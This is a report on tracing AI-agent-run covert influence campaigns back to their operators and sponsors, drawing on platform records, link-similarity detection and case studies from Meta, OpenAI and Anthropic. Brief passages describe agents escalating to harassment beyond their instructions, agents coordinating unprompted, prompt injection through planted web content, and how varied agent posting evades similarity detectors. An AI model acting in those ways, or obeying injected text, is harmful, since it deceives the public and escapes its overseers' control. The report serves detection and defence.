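# Tracing AI agents in influence campaigns back to the people who directed them

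## What it means to say who directed an agent

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to change what people believe or how they vote. Parties, charities and governments run many such campaigns under their own names. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert campaigns as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". These campaigns usually use a network of fake social media accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people.

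For years people ran the accounts in influence campaigns by hand or with simple scripts, but some campaigns now use AI agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a posting interface, so it can plan and act without a person approving each step. It can open an account, post, and reply to strangers. Attribution means working from the posts investigators see to a supported claim about who is responsible.

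Several people may be involved in directing one agent. The operator configures and runs it. The sponsor commissions or pays for the campaign and may never use the agent directly. Both are principals, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf the agent acts. In a small campaign, one person may be both operator and sponsor.

In a hypothetical campaign, agents run six hundred accounts that comment on a national election. A marketing firm configured the agents, and a client, whose name appears on none of the accounts, pays the firm. The firm is the operator, the client is the sponsor, and each is a principal.

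### Coordination, automation and responsibility

There are three separate questions about the 600 accounts: whether they act together, whether AI runs them, and who directs them. Evidence that answers one may not answer the other two.

To find coordination, detectors generally look for activity that is too similar across accounts to be independent, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a clear example. On 11 September 2025, a set of news sites that posed as independent published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The timing points to common control, but on its own it is weak evidence of deceit, because honest news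 sites that subscribe to the same wire service also publish matching stories at the same moment.

Whether AI wrote the text is a separate question. People who lack time or write the local language badly may openly use an AI tool to take part in politics, which Schroeder and colleagues list as a possible benefit. Paid staff can run a fake network without AI.

In a Kenyan case, Anthropic had unusually good evidence of how a user directed Claude. The user had asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Anthropic judged the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but did not learn which people or organisation were behind it.

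### The chain from a post to a sponsor

To attribute the invented campaign, an investigator has to trace a chain from its posts to its sponsor. Each post came from a platform account controlled by an agent run, meaning one execution of the agent's software. The run got its text and decisions from a model. The firm may have reached that model through an account with a model provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access, or it may have downloaded a model and run it on its own machines. The model account or the machine leads to the operator, whom the investigator then has to connect to the sponsor.

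| Link | Who holds the evidence | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Post to platform account | The social media platform | Any view of the model behind the account |
| Platform account to agent run | The operator, on the machine where the agent runs | A reason for the operator to share it |
| Agent run to model account or machine | The model provider; for a self-hosted model, only the operator | The provider's view of what the agent did elsewhere |
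| Model account or machine to operator | Model providers, payment firms, hosting and network companies | Proof that the named customer was the actual user |
| Operator to sponsor | The two parties, their banks and any intermediaries | A technical trace, if the sponsor never touched the agent |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents are hard to trace because the evidence is divided between the service that suffers the harm and the model provider. Agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave many of the same traces, so they are not inherently more anonymous. But the harmed service sees only the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, none of which identifies the model provider or its customer. The provider logs the input, output, time, session and customer account for each call to the model, but it cannot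 see the agent's tools, its actions on other sites, or the changes that the operator's software made to a message before passing it to the model. A complaint about a suspicious social media account therefore gives the provider no efficient way to find the matching session.

Chocron and colleagues describe a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the autonomous attack and began to reconstruct the agent's actions. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations, which turned out to be the source of the attack. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. This relied on the company running the agent to investigate as well, which the operator of a covert campaign will not do.

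Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already follow such a trail in a single incident by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal process. They see the problem as throughput, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations. That view seems too optimistic about identifying sponsors. They define attribution as identifying the operator who deployed the agent, so a perfect answer for the 600 accounts would name the marketing firm but not its client. They also exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's machines, where no provider keeps a log.

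### What agents add to an old problem

Much of this applies equally to campaigns people run by hand, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. Paid staff can hide behind fake accounts too, and their client can pay through an intermediary.

Agents make influence campaigns faster and larger. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas whose slang and posting rhythms vary enough to evade detectors of synchronized behavior. Agents can also cause harm that no operator intended, which rarely happens when a person types each message.

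AI agents may reduce what any one participant in an operation knows, and therefore how much a witness from inside it could reveal. Anthropic found operations in which shared files held the doctrine, the approved sources and the rules for evading detection, so the people producing content never needed to coordinate with or even know one another.

Agents may also coordinate without being ordered to. The World Economic Forum describes a University of Southern California study in which 500 AI agents on a simulated social network coordinated independently to promote a political candidate. If agents in a real campaign did the same, an investigator might find no instruction telling one account to support another, even though someone had set the goal.

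A hosted model helps the investigator by leaving a record with its provider, and no comparable record exists when a person writes the posts unaided. Anthropic points out that it is involved when content is produced, before it reaches the social platforms, and can sometimes disrupt an operation before it finds an audience.

### Degrees of direction

People decide much more in some campaigns than in others. Under the closest control, a person approves every post. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in 2026 seem to have worked roughly this way. They prompted ChatGPT in Russian for social media comments, mostly in English, which then appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Strictly speaking, they were using a chatbot, not an agent. This kind of use leaves fairly direct evidence of intent, since the user had to ask for the content.

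A person can instead set the goal and let agents choose the tactics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. The operator created a persona with a political alignment for each account. Claude then decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, so nobody at the service needed to choose who received each reply.

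Agents may also revise their intermediate goals. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work, then escalates to harassment. The agents in the invented campaign might likewise find that attacks on a local journalist draw more replies than comments about the candidates, and switch to those attacks. The firm launched the agents, but it would be false to say that it ordered the attacks.

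Sometimes an outsider directs the agent. An agent that reads web pages may follow instructions planted in them, an attack called prompt injection. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that starts sending out data after reading such a page. A rival could try the same on the 600 accounts by planting instructions in the replies they read. Stolen access also misleads investigators. Anthropic reports that intruders with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations, so the account record for that period points to the victim.

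Contractors put a company between the agent and the person who wanted the campaign. Anthropic traced about 70 fabricated news sites, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts that amplified them, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network's politics changed depending on who was paying. Some of the output suggested that some customers had a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict, but Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned it and found no evidence that any government directed it. In another case, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, sold access to a platform that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and mainly targeted Malaysia. A client who logs in to such a platform and chooses the targets is doing some of the operator's work, which makes the two roles harder to separate.

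Whoever benefits from the content did not necessarily pay for it. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news favourable to the Awami League, the party that had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

Real operations can mix these arrangements. Anthropic linked one network to the Iranian opposition group MEK and its political front. The network's members shared an agent platform whose long-term memory files let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee also ran an approval loop, and participants repeatedly used the phrase "per our contract". Anthropic thought central tasking was likely but could not verify the degree of central control.

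### Swarms and the capability ladder

The most autonomous campaigns have a name of their own. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

- it maintains persistent identities and memory;
- it coordinates towards shared objectives while varying tone and content;
- it adapts in real time to engagement, platform signals and human responses;
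- it operates with minimal human oversight;
- it can deploy across platforms.

The paper suggests that if such swarms develop their own norms and division of labour, investigators would mainly have to understand how the group behaves, rather than trace commands.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks in Africa, rework this definition so that researchers can test real campaigns against it. They treat the properties of a swarm as matters of degree, and they arrange AI-enabled influence operations on a ladder with four levels:

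1. **AI-assisted content production.** People use models to write, translate, summarise or vary political messages.
2. **Coordinated synthetic personas.** Many accounts keep distinct identities and spread aligned content, with people still directing most of it.
3. **Adaptive multi-agent campaigning.** Agents respond to engagement, alter messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts under reduced supervision.
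4. **Goal-revising malicious swarms.** Agents also modify intermediate objectives, redistribute tasks and sustain the campaign through feedback.

A large volume of AI-generated text does not make an operation a swarm, and neither do accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. Anthropic describes the Bangladeshi operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight, but it was heavily automated with little sign of adaptation. Its program produced fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and a second script queued the finished videos well in advance. The 2025 service in which Claude chose when to like or comment comes closer to the third level, though its operator still maintained separate political narratives for each client.

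The Africa paper found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. It predicts that operations combining people and AI will come first, and it treats the fourth level as speculative. This is moderately encouraging for attribution, because a person has been fairly close to the agent in the campaigns documented so far. However, the ladder measures autonomy, not sponsorship. A ministry could commission a campaign at any of the four levels, and a lone activist could run one at the lower levels without outside funding.

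### Thin identity

Attribution tries to connect each action of an AI to some human principal, a connection that the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call thin identity in *How to Count AIs*. They compare it with the Know Your Customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people in order to detect money laundering and fraud. The connection does not by itself make anyone liable, but it allows a court to ask whether a particular person acted wrongfully. It depends on telling agents apart, so that one agent's action is not attributed to another agent's principal.

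Thick identity, in their scheme, means sorting AI systems into lasting units with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agents directly. They consider this the more urgent project, because people who deploy agents cannot foresee or monitor everything the agents do. The argument is strongest for accidents and for agents that depart from their instructions. When people have set up a campaign to deceive, finding those people still comes first.

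Arbel and colleagues expect resistance. People already hide behind layers of subsidiaries and borrowed identities, and a new copy of an AI model is far easier to create than either. Even a user who means no harm has some reason to want an agent's actions to stay hard to trace, because any of them might bring liability. A sponsor who hires a contractor for deniability has a much stronger reason.

The phrase "some human principal" is also ambiguous. In the invented campaign, it could mean the employee who configured the agents, the marketing firm or the client. Arbel and colleagues want the law to reach the humans most able to control the agent. The firm probably has the most control over the wording of a reply, but the client controls whether the campaign exists at all. An attribution that names the firm may be correct and still leave out the person who wanted the election comments, so it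 needs to state which principal it means, as well as how precise and certain the claim is.

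## Evidence from platform records

A social platform holds far more information about an account than its posts. If the 600 accounts in the invented campaign were on Facebook, any visitor could read their names, comments and profile pictures. Meta could also look up the internet address and device used for each login, the phone number or email address used to register, the payment card used for advertisements, the accounts that administer each page, and the exact time of every action. Some of these records cover events the public never sees, such as a failed login or a rejected advertisement.

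Outsiders can still learn a lot from the public part of platform records. Before France's municipal elections in March 2026, a network of fake websites and accounts attacked candidates of the left-wing party La France Insoumise. Viginum, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, found at least 21 Facebook accounts that put the same link under one candidate's post between 00:01 and 00:02 on 6 March. It also found a new page whose first post was liked by 500 other Facebook pages on the day it appeared. Many of those pages had no followers and described themselves as beauty pages. Real voters rarely behave like this, so the public record was enough to show that the activity was artificial. It was much less useful for identifying who had arranged it. One of the few clues on the platforms was that a TikTok account for a supposed French Catholic association was located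 in Israel.

### Linking accounts to each other and to a person

Most platform records can do two jobs, but they do the first more easily than the second.

| Record | Ties accounts together when | Leads towards a person when |
|---|---|---|
| Connection address | Several accounts log in from the same address | The address belongs to a home or office |
| Device or browser | One machine opens many accounts | The same machine also opens someone's genuine account |
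| Registration details | Accounts share a phone number or email address, or sign up in a batch | The number has a subscriber with a real name |
| Advertising payments | One card pays for several pages | The bank knows the cardholder |
| Page administration | The same accounts run several pages | One administrator uses a genuine profile |
| Timing | Accounts repeatedly act together | Almost never; working hours suggest a time zone at most |

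Information that appears in the records of several accounts can link them even if it is false, but it must be accurate to lead to a person. For example, a false phone number used to register fifty accounts connects them as firmly as a real one would.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, describes operators who took precautions covering almost every row of this table. An Iranian network that posed as American activists and students connected only through hosting services and proxies in the United States and Canada. A proxy relays traffic so that the platform sees the proxy's address instead of the user's. A Russian network registered accounts with phone numbers from the places where its fake personas supposedly lived. Another Iranian network, aimed at African audiences, used devices with no history that might link its accounts. A third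 Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, kept separate staff and devices for each of its media brands so that losing one brand would not expose the others.

Operators can also buy accounts that someone else registered. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks the makers were probably storing them for later use. The registration record of such an account leads to the account farm, not to the campaign that uses it. Hacked accounts are even less useful for tracing, because their records lead to the victim.

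Payment records look more promising, since someone has to supply real money. One Russian network spent about $27,600 on Facebook advertisements, mostly in US dollars. Another spent about $6,400 in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The currency is a weak clue by itself because anyone can buy a foreign prepaid card, but the platform also has the card number, which a bank may be able to match to a customer. The Israeli network described below spent only about $100, so even a large operation can leave few payment records.

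AI agents that run 600 accounts still need IP addresses, real or imitated devices, and phone numbers that can receive confirmation codes. The firm could buy a separate set for every account, but that costs money, and a single lapse, such as using one IP address for two accounts, links records that the firm wanted to keep apart.

### Finding coordination by comparing what accounts share

Investigators have to look for coordination in public behaviour when the private records show no sign of it, or when they work outside the platform and cannot see those records. A standard method is to list every link each account has shared, then score each pair of accounts by the cosine similarity of their lists. If each list counts a link only once, this is the number of links in common divided by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. The score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical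 lists.

Suppose two accounts have each shared 40 links, and 30 of those links are the same. Their similarity is 30 ÷ √(40 × 40), or 0.75. Two ordinary accounts that each shared 40 links, with 3 in common, score 0.075.

Raw overlap can mislead, because thousands of unconnected people share the same big news story. The method therefore gives rare links more weight. The weight is often the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of accounts to the number that shared the link. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 1,000 of them shared gets a weight of 1 (in base 10), and a link that only 10 shared gets a weight of 3. The weighted similarity of two accounts is the sum of the squared weights of the links they both shared, divided by the square root of the product of each account's sum of squared weights for all the links it shared.

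The table applies this to three pairs. In the first, the 30 links on both lists are rare and the other 10 on each list are popular. In the second, the 30 links on both lists are popular and the other 10 on each are rare. In the third, the 3 links on both lists are popular and the other 37 on each are rare.

| Pair of accounts | Links in common, out of 40 each | Similarity before weighting | After weighting |
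|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts pushing the same obscure articles | 30 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Two readers of the same large newspaper | 30 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Two ordinary accounts | 3 | 0.075 | 0.009 |

Before weighting, the newspaper readers looked just as suspicious as the campaign accounts. Afterwards a cut-off of 0.5 separates them.

The investigator keeps only the pairs whose similarity is above the cut-off and draws them as a network, in which each account is a point and each strong similarity is a line. Most of the 179,700 possible pairs among 600 accounts should have no line between them. A clustering algorithm then picks out groups with many lines inside them and few leading out. If the cut-off is too low, the clusters fill up with enthusiasts who read the same blogs, and if it is too high, one campaign breaks into fragments that look unrelated.

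The same calculation works on hashtags, the posts each account replied to, or the minutes in which it was active. Platforms, unlike outsiders, can also run it on login addresses and devices.

A cluster is only a lead, because party volunteers who openly work through a daily list of articles would also form a tight cluster. Someone has to check whether the people in a cluster are real.

### When agents vary what they post

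This method works well on simple bots because they repeat themselves, but agents don't have to. Suppose the marketing firm gives its 600 agents a pool of 2,000 obscure articles, and each agent picks 40 at random. Two agents will then have 0.8 links in common on average (40 × 40 ÷ 2,000), which gives a similarity of 0.02, lower than the unweighted score of the ordinary pair. Nearly every pair falls below the cut-off, so the agents no longer show up as a cluster.

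The firm's accounts would still look very odd to anyone who examined them as a group, because about 12 of them share each article and hardly anyone else does. But to see this pattern, an investigator would have to add up thousands of faint overlaps, and the cut-off removes them.

Detectors can also compare the text of posts, as they do links, to catch accounts that paste the same message or change only a few words. Agents that each write in their own style can evade this check. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *IO Factory* that accounts can also join a conversation at different moments while pushing the same story. They argue that detectors should examine the accounts' collective behaviour over time, since each post may look ordinary. Detection is harder still when real people post centrally prepared AI text from their own accounts, because those accounts have genuine names,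 devices and histories.

Each agent can space out its posts and vary them, but some traces are harder to vary without giving up the purpose of the campaign. If the client wants one candidate attacked, the accounts together have to keep returning to that candidate. If the client wants a page to look popular, they have to comment on that page. The accounts may also all change subject within hours of a new instruction, or draw on the same short list of sources.

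IO Factory, a simulator that Olejnik and colleagues built, shows why even complete platform records give only a partial view of an influence campaign. Simulated civilians read and react to posts, while influence operators, also AI agents, post through public accounts. A manager reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators instructions through private channels, but never appears on the simulated platform. A real platform would have records of the operators' posts but not of the manager's instructions.

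The simulator records both sides and which civilians saw each post. A language model assesses each exposure, and a fixed rule determines how much that exposure changes the civilian's beliefs. The researchers measure the campaign's effect by comparing the civilians' beliefs with those in a matching run without influence operators. They ran configurations with up to 100,000 agents and could trace an overall result back to individual posts.

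This traceability exists because the software is designed to record every step, and it does not suggest that a platform could trace a hostile campaign equally well. Olejnik and colleagues also state that the measured effect does not estimate real-world persuasion. For attribution, the simulator would be more useful for testing detectors. Researchers could give a detector only the public posts, have it identify the operators, and check its answer against the private instructions.

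Even a perfect detector would leave it unclear whether a cluster of agents was following a manager's instructions, because agents that coordinate unprompted, as in the University of Southern California simulation, would form a very similar cluster.

### The networks Meta found in 2026

Every influence network that Meta disclosed in its August 2026 report used generative AI. The uses ranged from a single AI-generated profile photograph to automated production of text, images and video. One Russian network invented analysts and former officials and gave them matching AI photographs, biographies, research papers and videos in which they spoke to the camera.

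The closest match to the invented campaign came from Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and judged that the network was an influence-for-hire operation, probably working for several clients. The network had two layers, an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child". The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries that included France, the United Kingdom, Togo and Angola. Clusters of cheaper automated accounts commented on the main accounts' posts to make the posts look popular and spread them further.

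The operators had connected the cheaper accounts to an AI company's programming interface, which lets software send requests to a model without a person typing them. The model wrote comments to fit each post, so a detector that looked only for repeated text would probably have struggled to catch them. But hundreds of accounts that kept praising the same few pages would have left a clear pattern in who commented on whom. Meta does not explain exactly which signals exposed the network, saying only that it was already investigating suspected activity in the region.

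Meta concludes that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". It says it identified the networks in its report through behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which are hard to disguise completely even with AI. This is plausible, because better-written comments don't hide the fact that accounts share a device. Some outside evidence also supports it. Stargardter and Satter (2026) report in *France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say* that Google and TikTok each found parts of the French election operation on their own services, and that Viginum found much of it from public data.

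The claim is weak evidence of success, though, because Meta is assessing its own work and only on the networks it caught. The report cannot show how many networks Meta missed, and those are likely to be the ones that disguised their behaviour best. Information from OpenAI led Meta to one of the disclosed networks, which ran a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Others had time to build an audience. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Israeli network's Instagram accounts, although some of those followers may have been fake.

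The claim also provides little evidence about agents that adapt. Meta writes that it has not yet seen hostile groups use agentic AI extensively at scale, and that the defenders' advantage is unlikely to last indefinitely. So its record mostly covers people who used AI to produce content, or software that automated one task such as commenting. In a fairer test, outside researchers would run harmless fake networks of known size, some with adaptive agents, and count how many of the networks Meta found and how many genuine groups it removed by mistake.

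### Evidence from outside Meta

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an independent comparison of pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, suggests that the behaviour itself is changing. The company trained machine-learning models to find accounts with no declared government link that share pro-Russia or pro-China content and either post automatically or appear to misrepresent who runs them. On average, the models wrongly flagged about 14 of every 100 accounts they identified (86% precision) and missed about 17 of every 100 they should have flagged (83% recall).

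These accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, which suggests that nobody was using agents to create accounts in bulk. The operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. Pro-Russia accounts went from a median of two languages to six, and the share of their original posts that contained images more than quadrupled. Accounts on both sides posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia accounts went silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep.

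These changes cause problems for detectors that rely on speed and round-the-clock activity. They also make an account's creation date a weaker clue, since an account opened in 2024 may have a new purpose in 2026. But they have not made most of the accounts influential. A typical account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russia accounts a year with tens of thousands of followers, which received 17 to 22 responses per post and wrote much of the material that the others repeated. An investigator with limited time would do better to start with those accounts than with the thousands of others.

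Two Six Technologies infers the role of AI mainly from these trends, but the comparison has important gaps. It covers only one platform. It also leaves out accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, and disposable accounts that push a single story, which are the kinds of account a covert election campaign would be most likely to use. The trends include only accounts that the models flag, so an account that passed convincingly as a person would be missing. The company does not attribute any of the accounts to a government.

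Investigators can also use AI to search this material. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano et al., 2026) tests an agent that looks for foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) using DISARM, an open catalogue of the techniques used in influence operations. The agent chooses a technique, such as flooding a discussion with comments, predicts what it would look like in the data, and writes database queries to test the prediction. After up to 15 rounds, the system breaks its findings into small claims and checks each one statistically against accounts that people have already labelled.

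The researchers used two datasets:

- **A Chinese campaign on X.** This contained 40,863 posts about the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, from 617 accounts that the platform had tied to a state-backed operation and 157 ordinary accounts.
- **A Russian campaign on Telegram.** This contained 595,814 comments on Moldovan channels before and during the 2025 election, from 30,297 accounts. Human reviewers had confirmed 584 of them as bots.

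In the Moldovan data, the agent helped find more than 30 Russian bot accounts that the earlier investigation had missed, even though experienced analysts had already searched these channels for bots.

Neither dataset is a hard test of modern agents. The confirmed Telegram bots averaged about 148 comments each, compared with 17 for other accounts, and some of their comments contained obvious glitches. In the Chinese data, four out of five accounts belonged to the operation. On a real platform, such accounts would be a tiny minority, so false alarms would matter much more. That campaign dates from 2017 to 2019, before language models could run convincing accounts. The automatic checks also need labelled accounts, which investigators do not have at the start of a new case.

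Tseng and colleagues use "attribution" to mean matching a finding to a DISARM technique. The match describes how a campaign worked and could connect two campaigns that use the same unusual methods, but it does not identify the people behind either.

### Countries, "individuals" and missing clients

Meta's report contains nine short case studies besides its longer account of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it has tracked since 2022. Meta does not name the person, company or government agency responsible in any of the nine. It attributes three of the campaigns to "actors" in Iran or Russia, and others to "individuals" in Israel or Russia, or to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran. Its most precise description is of a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. In one Russian case, Meta adds that some of the people involved had previously been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian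 company that closed in 2023.

Meta may know more than it publishes. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that the company gave US law enforcement information about the Iranian network aimed at Americans. Readers outside the company cannot tell whether an unnamed "individual" in a public report is someone whose name and phone number Meta has passed on, or whether Meta has only a location that the proxies failed to hide.

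The Doppelganger section is much more specific. It names the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded. These identifications rest on several years of investigation and partly on evidence from other sources, including the US Department of Justice. Meta also found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor. Investigators have time to find such connections when a campaign persists, but they may not when a firm runs one election campaign and then closes.

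Hiring contractors also moves the instructions off the platform. In the French and Spanish case, Meta found links to foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals. Risky Bulletin's *African freelancers behind anti-US and anti-French disinfo campaigns* quotes Meta on another group of freelancers, who ran the same or slightly altered advertisements, often within two days of each other. They disguised words with the same spellings, such as "fr@nce". Meta inferred that someone was assigning the work centrally through channels outside its platform. The advertisements were good evidence of a common client or manager, but Meta could not read the messages that would have identified that client or manager.

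By May 2026, French authorities were examining whether an obscure Israeli firm called BlackCore had carried out at least part of the French election campaign operation. Stargardter and Satter had seen documents in which BlackCore claimed credit for a separate operation on behalf of an African government. When they asked Meta about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign but did not name a culprit. Viginum later concluded that BlackCore was probably behind the French campaign, though it could not establish the operators' exact role. Meta names no firm in its August entry on the Israeli "Mother-Child" network, and sharing a country and an election with BlackCore is not enough to attribute that network to the firm. Meanwhile, French intelligence agencies were looking for whoever had commissioned the French campaign.

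## Evidence from AI companies' account records

Meta could not read the freelancers' instructions, but a model provider can sometimes read such messages because operators use the model to write, translate or edit their plans, orders and progress reports.

An AI provider generally stores a customer's prompts, outputs, uploaded files, payment details and IP addresses. Operators can falsify payment and connection details, much as they do on social platforms. For example, Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian users registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's IP address. Prompts are harder to falsify because the user has to ask for what the campaign needs.

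Agents may leave a fuller record than people who type into a chatbot. A model normally retains no information between requests, so the agent's software resends the agent's standing instructions with each request, along with whatever the agent is responding to. If the 600 accounts in the invented campaign relied on a hosted model, the provider could have thousands of copies of the firm's instructions, each alongside the comment the model wrote in response. Anthropic found something similar in an operation it linked to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). One user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot". Across hundreds of sessions, the persona's master file gave Claude the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide.

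### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with social media posts that a group of users had generated with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that some of the accounts publishing these posts used the institute's name and logo. Others appeared to belong to ordinary people but did little except share the institute's articles.

The posts led to the institute's website, which gave an address in Israel and listed experts such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. The site promoted a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI's models had not written the site's articles, so the investigators had to use public evidence. They sampled 36 articles and found 34 of them elsewhere on the internet, some under different authors' names.

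The users' other requests linked them to more Telegram channels. One user wrote German posts for a channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels were doing. The public could see that some of these channels promoted the institute, and the account records also showed that one person had designed logos for all of them.

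OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They used VPNs, which they would have needed in Russia because OpenAI blocks access from there. The website also called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition"; "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

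Most of these clues are weak on their own. Using a VPN shows only that someone wanted to hide their location, and many Russian speakers live outside Russia, including in Israel. The instruction to hide Russian traces is stronger evidence, because it reveals what the users thought would give them away. OpenAI published no connection data, so outsiders cannot tell how much its conclusion depends on technical evidence.

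OpenAI did not attribute the operation to the Russian government and did not explain why, but the reason is probably that its evidence covered only the people using ChatGPT. The published evidence does not include an order, a payment or the name of an employer, and a state agency, a contractor or a group of sympathisers could have produced the same posts. The Russian summaries could equally have been for a superior or for the user who requested them. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the users in Russia.

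In *International Burke Institute*, Šlerka (2026) reports that leaked documents show that the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, was planning influence operations as early as 2024. Such plans make the firm a reasonable suspect but would not by themselves prove that it ran the institute.

The institute denies that it is a front. It argues that other people's use of its publications is not evidence of cooperation or shared funding (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). This is a fair objection to relying on the posts alone, since Russian operators could promote an honest think tank without its knowledge. But it does not explain the copied articles or the experts who had never heard of the institute. One of these experts, Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic,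 told Šlerka's newsroom that he had nothing to do with the institute.

The website had also credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that the site changed the credit to one of the real authors after OpenAI pointed this out. Whoever controls the site evidently followed the accusations closely, but this does not show that they knew the ChatGPT users.

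Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta discovered that the operators had also tried to place fake research papers by nonexistent authors on real academic websites. A platform that receives such a tip can search its own records for more accounts, including some that never posted anything written with ChatGPT.

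### Reports to an unnamed superior

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two campaigns that used invented organisations or journalists as cover. In the Russian campaign, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", the users mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unspecified higher-ups, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The records therefore showed that the operators answered to superiors, but OpenAI could not identify them.

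The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The Russian users appear to have controlled it through an invented person named Mia Clark (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The center's local employees did much of its research and seem not to have known that they worked for Russians. If investigators had started with those employees, they would have met people who could honestly deny any part in a covert campaign.

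OpenAI saw signs of a connection between the campaign and Politology, a Russian organisation also known as La Compania, but did not formally attribute the campaign to it, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

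People who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, so internal reports are better evidence of what a team was trying to do than of what it achieved. OpenAI checked some of the claims against public sources. The users had produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings with ChatGPT, and some of their false stories spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation at level five of six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level.

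In the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", users invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen publications, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The users had ChatGPT improve the articles, prepare the pitches, write batches of comments and draft internal reports. The account records linked all seven journalists, a connection that an editor who received one pitch would have had little chance of making. But the records led only to users who wrote mostly in Persian and appeared to be in Iran, and OpenAI named no person or organisation.

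### Plans and work reports from China

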